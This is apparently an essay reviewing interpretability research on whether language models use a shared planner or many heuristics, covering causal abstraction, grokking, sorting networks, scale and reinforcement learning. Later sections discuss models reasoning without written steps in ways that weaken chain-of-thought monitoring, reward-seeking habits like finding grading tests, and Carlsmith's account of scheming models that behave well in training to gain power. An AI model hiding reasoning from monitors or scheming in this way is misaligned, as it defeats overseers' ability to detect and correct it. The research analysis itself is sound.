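An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and find a neat algorithm in a network that doesn't use it, especially with a flexible method. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers often look for a map between the algorithm's intermediate values and the network's activity. They replace one of these values with its value from another input, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. This test is strict if the map is simple. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm that solves a task will match any network that solves it.

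The theorem assumes, among other things, that the network's activity at each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that for every possible answer, some pattern of activity at that layer produces it. A sufficiently complex map can then recover the whole input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and set the network's activity to a pattern that produces that answer. This means the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

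Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen with Pythia language models on another name-completion task. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm first works out the order of the names and then uses that order to pick one. With a complex non-linear map, the algorithm almost perfectly matched untrained models with random weights. It also matched models too small to learn the task. With linear maps, only the fully trained version of the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match.

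Using only linear maps therefore seems a sensible precaution, but it could miss algorithms that a network stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that such forms exist. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that nobody has yet found one that a pretrained language model uses to represent a variable in an algorithm. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. For example, months represented on a circle lie in a plane that a linear map can pick out, even though the number of the month doesn't rise steadily in any direction. Sutter and colleagues count some evidence of this kind as non-linear, while the 2025 paper counts it as linear with more than one dimension. Under the second definition, linear maps would miss much less.

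Linear methods can still mislead. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku's character count lies on a curve, whose extra dimensions allow an attention head to compare the count with the line width by rotation. A linear probe predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, so a straight line would have been simpler and fitted the data well, but it would have given the wrong account of how the model makes the comparison. Similarly, what looked like a carry signal in Llama's arithmetic turned out to be the tens digit.

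### Tests that separate the cases

In the months example, a circle that an analyst has split into 144 rules gives the same answers as a table that really has 144 entries. The two also respond similarly to many ablations, but they differ in other ways.

| Test | One algorithm, split by the analysis | 144 separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Move an internal value into another task | The other task uses the value correctly | The value has little effect, or an unpredictable one |
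| Leave some combinations out of training | The model mostly gets them right, and its errors are near the right month | The model fails unless another rule happens to cover the case |
| Find an edit that shifts the answers for August, then apply it to other months | All the answers shift by the same amount | Only the answers for August shift reliably |
| Repeat the analysis with different tools | The list of rules changes, but one short description keeps predicting the results | Similar rules keep appearing, and no short description predicts the results as well |

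The patches that Feucht and colleagues made between sums and questions about months are a good example of the first test. They moved an intermediate value, which matters because the model could have written down a finished answer without any shared calculation. Schiffman went further by testing transfer between models. In the task with Mary and John, a linear formula relates activity at the repeated name to activity at the end of the sentence. A formula fitted to one language model explained 60% of another model's response to a change at the repeated name. The second model's own formula explained 77%, and the transferred formula explained none of the response when the alignment between the models was scrambled.

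The second test is to try new inputs. A general procedure with a little noise should stay close to the right answer on any input, while a set of rules should fail where the training data has gaps. Failures are hard to interpret on their own, though, as the hidden map in one of the taxi models showed. They are more useful when researchers can predict them from the proposed mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues found that certain character sequences, which they call visual illusions, disrupt Haiku's count by interfering with particular attention heads. Describing the count as a set of separate ranges would give much less reason to expect these illusions.

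The third test is whether an edit chosen on a few cases works on all cases. Schiffman found a single direction in each of the six models that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%. Schiffman had found the direction using only "is", "are", "was" and "were", but the edit also produced errors with other verbs, such as "artificial intelligence have". So the models seem to have one general variable for grammatical number.

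That result doesn't show how the models work out the number. The direction appears in late layers, and a bag of heuristics would also add up to a single score by then, so editing that score would change the output either way. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for agreement in a model from the same family, and those neurons could be separate rules that all write to this direction. To distinguish one algorithm from many rules, researchers have to edit earlier, before the supposed rules operate, and check that the rules' activity changes as it would under one algorithm. Schiffman's experiment on names comes closer. Reversing the activity at the repeated name, less than halfway through most of the models, also reversed the answer, and the linear formula predicted 61–87% of the resulting change at the end of the sentence.

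Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods differ more. Two sparse dictionaries can both divide the same circle into many features because both favor sparse features, and two cosine fits will both return waves. A neuron-level analysis, a dictionary and a geometric description have less in common, so a conclusion supported by all three is more convincing. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network is another useful check, because that copy can't have learned the algorithm and the analysis shouldn't find it there. The complex maps that Sutter and colleagues tested would have failed this check.

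## What changes with training and scale

A model that lacks a shared planner might develop one with more training, more parameters or a different kind of training. Most studies so far have examined finished models of modest size, so the rules they found could be an early stage. This possibility is hard to test because no finding about an existing model can refute it. But researchers have watched mechanisms form during training, and their results give some idea of how often one mechanism replaces another.

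### Thirteen checkpoints of Pythia

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a model does arithmetic by rules from the start or uses another method first. They chose Pythia-6.9B because its developers had published checkpoints from training. They examined 13 checkpoints, starting at step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, and ending with the last at step 143,000.

The model developed its rules gradually, with more of the final model's heuristic neurons following their final rule at each successive checkpoint. Earlier checkpoints also had heuristic neurons that later lost their role, but these mattered less. On average, the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for 79% of the contribution of all heuristic neurons at a checkpoint. Deleting the rules that matched a problem ruined the model's accuracy at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier or competing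 mechanism. They suggested that models may learn simple strategies early and then overfit to them.

Pythia showed no switch from rules to an algorithm in 120,000 training steps, which is evidence against the simplest version of "not yet", in which a model makes that switch after enough training. But the series starts when the model could already do arithmetic, so it would miss any earlier change. The labels are also ambiguous, since neurons that implement the dials for addition would match many of the same rules and could also improve gradually. And Pythia was still very bad at subtraction at the end, so it may not have learned enough to show what a model does once it masters arithmetic.

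### Grokking

In small networks, one mechanism sometimes does replace another. In the classic example, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on part of the table for addition modulo 113. Like Schiffman's networks, it memorised its training sums long before it could solve new ones. The Clock algorithm began forming while the network's scores on new sums were still poor, and those scores jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

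Grokking is the best precedent for the idea that a model relying on heuristics may not yet have learned a more general mechanism. A network trained on addition first memorised its training sums and only later learned an algorithm for adding. A researcher who dissected it early on would have found memorised sums and could easily have concluded that it would never learn an algorithm. The change happened because both mechanisms fitted the training sums, and weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. Memorisation needs larger weights as the number of sums grows, while the algorithm needs weights of about the same size for any number of sums.

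Language models face less of this pressure, because weight decay never dominates their training and adding another rule can still help. They also see much of their text only once or a few times, which makes memorising it less useful. Nikankin and colleagues noted that it is unclear whether findings from such small, specialised models extend to large general ones. In the grokking experiment, the model ended up with a fixed calculation that doesn't compare outcomes.

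### Two ways to sort a list

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found a case where long training doesn't lead a network to the more general method, although grokking might suggest that it would. They trained transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, given in random order, from smallest to largest. Each network had two layers, one more than the task needs, with one attention head per layer. Every batch contained new lists, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorising them. The networks reached 100% accuracy early, and the researchers continued training to a total of 60,000 steps.

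The researchers then switched off the attention head in the second layer. Some networks ("single-stage") sorted as well as before, while others ("two-stage"), which used both attention layers, failed on almost every list. Almost none fell in between. The difference came from the random starting weights, since the training data was the same. When intact, both kinds of network sorted 16 numbers equally well, but only the two-stage networks could sort much longer lists.

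The reason is how close together the numbers are. If a list contains *K* different numbers between 1 and *N*, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

$$\bar g = \frac{N+1}{K+1}.$$

With numbers up to 256, the average gap between neighbours is about 15 in a list of 16 numbers but only 2 in a list of 128, so very close neighbours are rare in training but common in long lists. A single-stage network attends to the next number and some slightly larger ones, and its MLPs seem to choose between them. It gave noticeable attention to an average of 3.6 numbers at the training length and 8.7 on lists eight times as long, where the first layer of a two-stage network averaged 3.1.

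In two-stage networks, the first layer usually finds the next number when it is very close. Otherwise the second layer does most of the searching, and the first layer can help by providing a rough upper limit. If the last number written was 250 and the limit is 270, the second layer only has to search between them. To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to numbers of their choice. The second layer's attention usually landed between the current number and the chosen one. It moved up as the chosen number rose, but levelled off at around 300.

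Small changes to the setup decided which method the networks learned.

| Setup | Numbers up to | Share of two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers start with weights of scale 0.010 | 128 | 26% |
| Second layer starts at 0.013 instead | 128 | 100% |
| First layer starts at 0.012 instead | 128 | 0% |
| Narrow network (32 dimensions) | 256 | 100% |
| Wide network (80 dimensions) | 256 | 0% |

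The wider networks all learned the method that fails on long lists, the opposite of what we would expect if greater scale led to better methods. This may be because they could distinguish similar numbers with one layer and didn't need the second. When the researchers checked the networks in the width experiment again after more training, at 100,000 steps, none had switched methods, though a few could no longer sort.

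The failure on long lists probably won't carry over to language models, which typically have dozens of heads per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every network could sort long lists, even those with one layer. Using more layers also isn't always better. On the simpler task of finding the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks did better on long lists. The two-stage networks did poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is more common in long lists.

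Models trained on the same data to the same training score can still use different mechanisms. When researchers study a single trained language model, they learn what one training run produced, and another run might have produced a different mechanism. Large models are too expensive to train a hundred times, so nobody knows how much their mechanisms vary between runs.

### How large the studied models are

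Researchers have studied the internal mechanisms of language models that mostly have fewer than 15 billion parameters. The largest, a version of Llama 3, has 70 billion. The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion. So the evidence about mechanisms comes mainly from models much smaller than the ones people worry about.

Model size has had mixed effects in the range studied so far. Nikankin and colleagues reported similar results for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which suggests that a nine-fold increase in size need not change how a model does arithmetic. But arithmetic isn't a task where one would expect a planner to appear, and only the larger Qwen-3 models could plan for "an accountant". We can infer little from either result about models ten times larger than these.

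### Harder problems without written steps

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes at most.

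This ability seems to depend heavily on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps when the pretrained model has a lower perplexity, which is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

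Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each of the *T* tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence of a strong correlation.

These results make it harder to argue that prediction training can only produce shallow tricks, but they don't show what the models do internally. Perplexity is an average over all kinds of text, and a model can lower it by learning more facts, more rules or better algorithms. Either a larger bag of heuristics or a new planner would therefore lower perplexity.

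The time a student needs to solve a problem is also a poor measure of how many steps a model takes. A student who adds the first thousand odd numbers one by one might need an hour, while one who knows that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² can answer 1,000,000 immediately. A model trained on a lot of mathematics may know many such shortcuts, including obscure ones, but it could also be running several steps of a real search. A better test would use new problems with a known minimum number of dependent steps, such as unfamiliar graphs that require a certain lookahead. If the longest lookahead a model can manage doubles with each extra layer, the model is probably merging stretches of a route in parallel, and if it rises by one, the model is probably tracing the route one step per layer.

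Architectures may also be changing in ways that help models plan internally. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without written steps. The looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once for each token, may be one such change. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes a released model that runs its middle layers three times. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that GPT-6 Astra is also looped, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

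Looping weakens the argument from a fixed number of layers. In the Othello example, a network without looping needed a new copy of the flip calculator for each move. A looped network could use one copy for three moves in a row, because its second run on C3 can read the board that its first run worked out for D3. Three runs would still cover only a small part of a 60-move game. But a search step should be easier to learn once than separately in each layer, as the Sokoban agents also suggest. The open language models in the arithmetic and rhyming studies don't loop, so their circuits may be a poor guide to models that do.

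### Search in written reasoning

Millidge distinguishes optimisation within one forward pass from optimisation across several, which implies that a system can plan even if no single pass contains a planner. Suppose a model has to choose a route to the hospital. It writes that the bridge takes 12 minutes but is closed, that the ring road takes 20, and that the embankment takes 17, then picks the embankment. Each pass does something fairly simple, such as recalling a travel time, and the final choice only requires finding the smaller of two numbers already in the text. But the process as a whole predicts where different actions lead and compares the results. This process works for any goal someone can describe in the prompt, and changing the description changes the plan.

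Writing also eases the depth limit, as it did in the search tasks. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can perform up to 60,000 layer steps in sequence instead of 60. The steps may also be easier to learn. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) discusses a conjecture that models can learn a chain of reasoning when each step depends on only a few earlier tokens. Searching a graph in writing fits, since each step is mostly a lookup.

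The steps can also be vectors instead of words. The same researchers trained models to produce such intermediate "thoughts" using gradually harder problems and feedback on the final answer alone. The method worked on graph reachability (whether a path connects two nodes) and other tasks, matching or beating similar methods that train on examples of the intermediate steps. A model like this could search over many steps without leaving a record people can read, and again no single pass would have to contain the whole search.

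So finding a bag of heuristics in one forward pass is weak evidence about whether a reasoning model can plan, because the bag may supply the individual steps of a search that runs through the text. A written search is not proof of planning either, since a model may list several options after its activations have already determined the choice. Researchers can test whether the model uses the written search by editing the text, for example by changing the embankment's time from 17 minutes to 27. If it does, it should switch to the ring road. The AISI result makes this test more important, because a model that can solve hard problems without writing has less need to use what it writes.

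### What reinforcement learning strengthens

Reinforcement learning is the main way that developers train models to reason in writing. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes early work on such training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought", which suggests that much of the ability was already there. *Select and Improve* (2026) supports a similar view with controlled experiments, in which reinforcement learning could train a model to use different strategies it had seen in pretraining for different problems. Choosing the right strategy sometimes mattered more than improving the strategies themselves. A model trained this way could get much better at many tasks by choosing better among separate methods, without merging them.

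Two recent frameworks describe how training makes some behaviours more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where *z* is 1 for answers that have some trait and 0 for the others, and *w* is how strongly training reinforces each answer. Suppose that a model compares several options in 20% of its answers. These answers are right 60% of the time, and the others are right 30% of the time. If training reinforces each answer in proportion to its success, the share of answers that compare options rises from 20% to 33% in one round.

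The equation depends only on correlation, so a trait can spread without causing success. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in language models. Text that looks like planning could spread in the same way if it accompanies good answers, so an increase in such text after training is weak evidence of a planner.

The other framework is more directly relevant to "not yet". *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, breaks down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. For example, if a shortcut raises the reward by 0.6 in one of *n* equally common environments and does nothing in the others, its average benefit is 0.6/*n*.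 A general strategy that raises the reward by 0.3 in every environment therefore does better once there are more than two environments.

Frontier models train on many kinds of task, so the calculation gives good reason to think that they face more pressure towards general strategies than Pythia did. But it assumes that the strategy is already shared, so that practice in one environment strengthens it in the others. If a model searches for chess moves with one mechanism and for software bugs with another, training on chess doesn't strengthen the second. The prediction also applies to any strategy that transfers, such as seeking reward. A model could seek reward by planning, or by following a habit such as looking for the tests that will grade its work.

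### Results that would refute "not yet"

Another bag of heuristics in a small model would not refute "not yet". The reply has to predict something about a series of models, and the natural prediction is that the machinery for comparing outcomes becomes more widely shared as models get better at planning. Researchers could measure this by finding the components that compare outcomes in several planning tasks, disabling those for one task at a time, and testing the model on all of them:

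$$S = \frac{\text{average of } D_{ij} \text{ for } i \neq j}{\text{average of } D_{ii}}$$

*D*ᵢⱼ is the fall in accuracy on task *j* after disabling the components for task *i*, minus the fall after disabling the same number of random components. If disabling the chess components lowers accuracy by 40 points in chess and 2 in route-finding, and disabling the route-finding components lowers it by 40 points in route-finding and 2 in chess, *S* is 0.05. With a fully shared planner, *S* would be close to 1.

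It would be strong evidence against "not yet" if *S* stayed near zero across a series of models that got steadily better at planning on unfamiliar problems without writing. The evidence would be stronger if the series included looped models and models trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. To make the result convincing, researchers would first have to show that their method can find the search steps in a network known to plan, such as the tree transformer. Because of the sorting result, they would also need several training runs at the smaller sizes. They should also try to transplant intermediate results from one task to another, because spare copies of a shared search step could hide the damage from ablation.

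Nobody has run this experiment. The hardest part would be finding the components of a large model that compare outcomes, which researchers have not yet done for any open-ended task. Until they do, defenders of the "not yet" view could make it easier to test by predicting what model size or kind of training will produce a planner.

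## How far the findings count against a shared planner

The case against a shared planner starts with tasks much simpler than planning. If training favoured one reusable procedure wherever one would work, we should see it in these tasks too. Othello has a single rule for flipping discs, yet Othello-GPT seems to track who owns them partly with rules tied to particular squares. Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of narrowly tuned neurons behind arithmetic, which schools teach as one method. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models prepare for a coming word differently when choosing "an" before "accountant" than when writing a rhyme. If training doesn't produce a single procedure for simple tasks, it seems optimistic to expect it to produce a search procedure shared between chess, travel and contracts.

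The best reply to these findings is that training sometimes merges tasks. Llama-3.1-8B uses largely the same few neurons to add months, hours and ordinary numbers. Othello-GPT's fixed number of layers also left little room for an alternative to separate heuristics. A shared planner would reduce duplication more than a general rule for flipping discs would, because many more tasks could use it.

Critics can answer that months and hours were easy to merge because both can be turned into numbers. A shared planner would need a common format for situations, goals and outcomes, so that the same search step could work on a chess position and a contract. The closest thing researchers have found is an encoding of a coding sub-task that works in both Python and C++. The lack of evidence for a more general format seems to be the critics' best point, although few studies have looked for one.

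### Tasks that don't need a planner

Adding two numbers and listing legal moves don't require a planner, so we would largely expect a model to use heuristics on these tasks whether or not it can plan.

Critics have a partial reply. Supporters of the hypothesis often argue from a general pressure towards compact, reusable machinery, and that pressure should affect arithmetic as well as planning. Finding heuristics in arithmetic therefore takes away some of the support for a planner. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much:

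$$\frac{P(\text{planner}\mid E)}{P(\text{no planner}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{planner})}{P(\text{no planner})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{planner})}{P(E\mid\text{no planner})}$$

Here *E* is a finding. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular model contains a shared planner, then learns one of three things about it.

| Finding | Chance of this finding if there is a planner | Chance if there is none | Probability of a planner afterwards |
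|---|---|---|---|
| The model does arithmetic by heuristics | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| A method that detects 80% of planners finds none on a task that demands planning | 20% | 95% | 8% |
| A method that detects 20% of planners finds none on the same task | 80% | 95% | 27% |

The arithmetic result barely changes the estimate because it was likely with or without a shared planner. The failed search lowers the estimate a lot if the search method is good, but very little otherwise. With a good method, the two findings together would bring the estimate down to 7%, almost entirely because of the search.

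More studies of arithmetic wouldn't lower the estimate much either. Ten of them would bring it down to 12% if they were independent, but they aren't. If a model has a planner but doesn't use it for arithmetic, all ten studies will miss it for the same reason.

The objection that the models are too small works in a similar way. Suppose the 30% is the probability that a frontier model has a planner, but researchers search a much smaller model. The small model has a 20% chance of containing a planner if the frontier model has one, and no chance otherwise. Even with the better method, the search would fail to find a planner 80% of the time if the frontier model has one and 95% if it doesn't, so a failed search lowers the estimate only to 27%.

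The studies of arithmetic and legal moves resemble the case in the first row. No study of a language model clearly belongs in the second row. The work on couplets comes closest, but rhyming hardly requires a planner. Also, nobody has measured how often the methods used on Qwen-3 would detect a planner in a model that had one.

### Planners that the methods would miss

There are several reasons to think current methods would often miss a planner. One is the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* argues for heuristics but concedes that this effect is "certainly contaminating our evidence", since simple rules are easier to recover than complex structures.

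Another problem is specific to the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced. Their method holds the model's attention patterns fixed while measuring how features affect each other, so it leaves out whatever determines which tokens each head attends to. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku computed whether a line of text was nearly full, an attention head did the comparing. If a planner compared options in the same way, such a circuit could show what the chosen option contributed without showing why it was chosen.

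Researchers may also be looking for the wrong thing. Hanna and Ameisen point out that most earlier work on latent planning looked for signs of a goal, not for reasoning about how to reach it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* questions whether an optimizer would be a separate module. The Sokoban agent supports that doubt because its plan is spread over most of its memory channels and an early study missed how it compares routes.

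Critics can reply that researchers have already found search procedures in small transformers that solve tree and graph problems, and a shared addition step in Llama. A planner in constant use should be even easier to find, since damaging it would harm many tasks at once. But the researchers who found the search procedures and the addition step knew roughly what a solution would look like. Most circuit studies also test a damaged model on only one task, so they would seldom detect harm to others.

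The objection is reasonable for now, but it should weaken as the methods improve. If every failed search leads to a new explanation of why it missed the planner, the shared-planner hypothesis can no longer be tested.

### Whether "not yet" is a prediction

The reply that models haven't developed a planner yet carries the same risk. johnswentworth expected trained systems to favour general-purpose search "assuming the architecture is expressive enough, and the environment varies enough". Without a threshold for either condition, a defender can avoid refutation by blaming any negative result on an inadequate architecture or dataset.

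The same post and its comments also contain ideas that can be turned into real predictions.

- **A jump across tasks.** johnswentworth raised the possibility of a rapid gain in general ability once a system learns general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many general heuristics. Several unrelated planning tasks should then improve at about the same point in training. If models only accumulate rules, there is less reason for the improvements to coincide.
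- **An effect of novelty.** Thane Ruthenis commented that agents in the real world often face problems they couldn't have memorised, which puts direct pressure on them to become general. Of two models of the same size, the one trained on constantly changing problems should therefore be more likely to develop a planner. If that model planned well using only separate rules, nobody could blame the result on its size.
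- **An effect of recurrence.** Ivan Vendrov commented that the chance to reuse one search step on smaller problems favours search only in recurrent networks, which excluded the popular transformers of 2022. Looped transformers should therefore share more of their planning machinery than ordinary ones of similar ability.

The post persuaded Vendrov that inner search was substantially more likely than he had thought, because methods for generating heuristics would be useful on so many problems. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, he had argued that neural networks face nothing like the limit on genome capacity that pushed evolution towards compact designs. He still rejected the argument that training favours search because search is compact, since weight decay favours small weights rather than short descriptions.

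The critics' position needs limits too, because an unlimited bag of heuristics can describe any mechanism. One could cap how many other rules each rule depends on, or how many kinds of text the model uses it in. Critics could also accept that training would eventually produce a general procedure, but hold that models will become extremely capable through rules long before then.

Rohin Shah, quoted in *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, made the bolder forecast that heuristics would become more and more general as systems improve, but would not separate naturally into an objective, a world model and a search. Defenders of a planner also expect models to become more general, so evidence that a new model can handle many unfamiliar tasks won't settle the disagreement unless researchers also find out how it does so.

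### Search that consists of heuristics

Even a complete list of a model's heuristics might not be evidence that the model lacks a planner, because a planner can be made up of heuristics, as the Sokoban agent's planner is. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* acknowledges this possibility.

People's planning also seems to depend heavily on rules. johnswentworth describes someone planning a trip to the grocery store. The person's calendar is nearly full but there are plenty of shops, so they pick a time first and then a shop close to where they will be then. They also need to get frozen food home quickly, so they choose a slot at the end of the day. They start by ignoring most of the constraints, solve that easier problem, and then add the other constraints back, without ever listing whole plans and comparing them.

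Someone who recorded this person's thoughts might find only heuristics, such as "settle the time first" and "buy frozen food last". The method that produced them is the general part, and it also works for quite different problems. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the rule of preferring squares with a shorter straight-line distance to the exit. Nathan Helm-Burger commented that a good test of generality would be whether a system can generate new heuristics for a new problem or only reuses a few it already has. Nobody has traced how a language model would generate new heuristics internally.

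Part of the disagreement is over definitions. johnswentworth defines general-purpose search as any process that accepts a wide range of goals and returns plans that achieve them, whether or not it compares consequences internally. Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment that this seems to include the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which takes any set of points and returns the best line without comparing it to other lines. Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for processes that propose options and evaluate them.

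Under the broader definition, a large enough bag of heuristics could count as general-purpose search, so the studies of heuristics would have little bearing on whether models have it. A shared planner must also compare consequences and reuse the same machinery to do so. Defenders who fall back on the broader definition can no longer assume that there is a single search step to find or a single goal parameter to edit.

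### One goal or many drives

Whether a model has one planning procedure is a separate question from whether it has one goal. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of human values as many influences on decisions, called shards, that become active in particular contexts. For example, if a friend's smile feels rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend. Over time, these thoughts develop into a shard that favours friendship in similar situations.

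*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* suggests that shard theory is more likely to be right if networks mostly consist of heuristics. But many separate rules could all serve a single goal, as a taxi driver's rules serve the passenger's destination. Many shards could also share one planner, with the active shards setting its goal. The post quotes Turner's hope that interpretability will determine whether networks learn "a universal mesa objective, versus contextually activated objectives". Studies of arithmetic can't settle this question, because arithmetic involves neither kind of objective.

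The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a related distinction in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. In the section *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, he notes that discussions of AI risk usually assume a clean system, in which a separate engine pursues whatever is in a "goal slot". That is close to a shared planner with a goal parameter. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, and the system's goals are hard to separate from its abilities and beliefs.

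Carlsmith places humans somewhere between a unified planner and a bag of heuristics. People can reason through almost any task described to them, so he thinks they have some kind of reusable engine for this, and that AI systems able to match people on diverse tasks should have one too. But people also take a cookie because they walked past the jar. Practised heuristics can even beat explicit reasoning in a familiar setting. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who thinks through every trade, though the same instincts could fail in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith therefore expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to stay messy to some extent.

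On this view, finding heuristics in a model is unsurprising and doesn't rule out a planner, which may work alongside them. Messy internals count more against the idea of a separate goal parameter, because if a model's goals are mixed up with its skills, neither training nor a researcher could cleanly redirect the model by changing one variable.

### Whether a bag of heuristics could pursue goals competently

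Melanie Mitchell is more sceptical about what heuristics can achieve. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she argues that a large enough collection of them can look like a world model but will be brittle in sufficiently unfamiliar situations. She uses "world model" to mean something causal and abstract that a system can use without too much work. She compares Othello-GPT's rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions. The rules mostly give the right answers, but she doubts they could easily adapt to a 10×10 board.

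Mitchell thinks people probably use both heuristics and abstract models. She suspects that people rely on abstraction because they have limited memory, speed and energy and live in a changing world, so AI systems might need similar constraints to develop it. If she is right, making language models larger may not be enough, because larger models have more room for rules.

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell concludes from the uneven abilities of current systems that any world models they have "are not like ours". Unevenness fits a bag of heuristics well, since some areas will have better rules than others, but it also fits a shared planner with a good model of chess and a poor model of kitchens. Some of the failures the essay cites, including those on school maths problems with irrelevant clauses, also come from tests on older models.

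Heuristics can pursue a goal reliably when a system can check its position after every step. The taxi model's compass lets it recover from many detours without planning for them. Heuristics work less well when mistakes are permanent, as they can be in Sokoban. A system that relies only on heuristics should therefore do worst on unfamiliar problems with irreversible steps, so these problems would be a good test of whether a model has anything more.

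Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internals. If they are right, there may be no objective answer to whether a bag of heuristics really has goals. Researchers could still test for a shared planner by damaging one set of components and checking whether this harms many tasks, because the result doesn't depend on the observer.

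For safety, a model's competence matters more than whether we call it a planner. Carlsmith thinks messy systems could still seek power, as people do, but he suggests that scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does. A helpful model can get much of its reward through good habits, whereas a schemer has to calculate that behaving well serves its goals and be ready to stop when it no longer does.

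A schemer's values might also interfere with its work. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would distract him and make him handle the animals more gently. If a model's values and skills are mixed in the same way, training could favour models that do the task for its own sake over schemers. But many people with ulterior motives work well, such as Carlsmith's example of spies in governments they despise.

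If heuristics also dominate in larger models, scheming within a single forward pass would be somewhat less likely. A model that reasons in writing could still scheme in its text, where a monitor would have a better chance of catching it.
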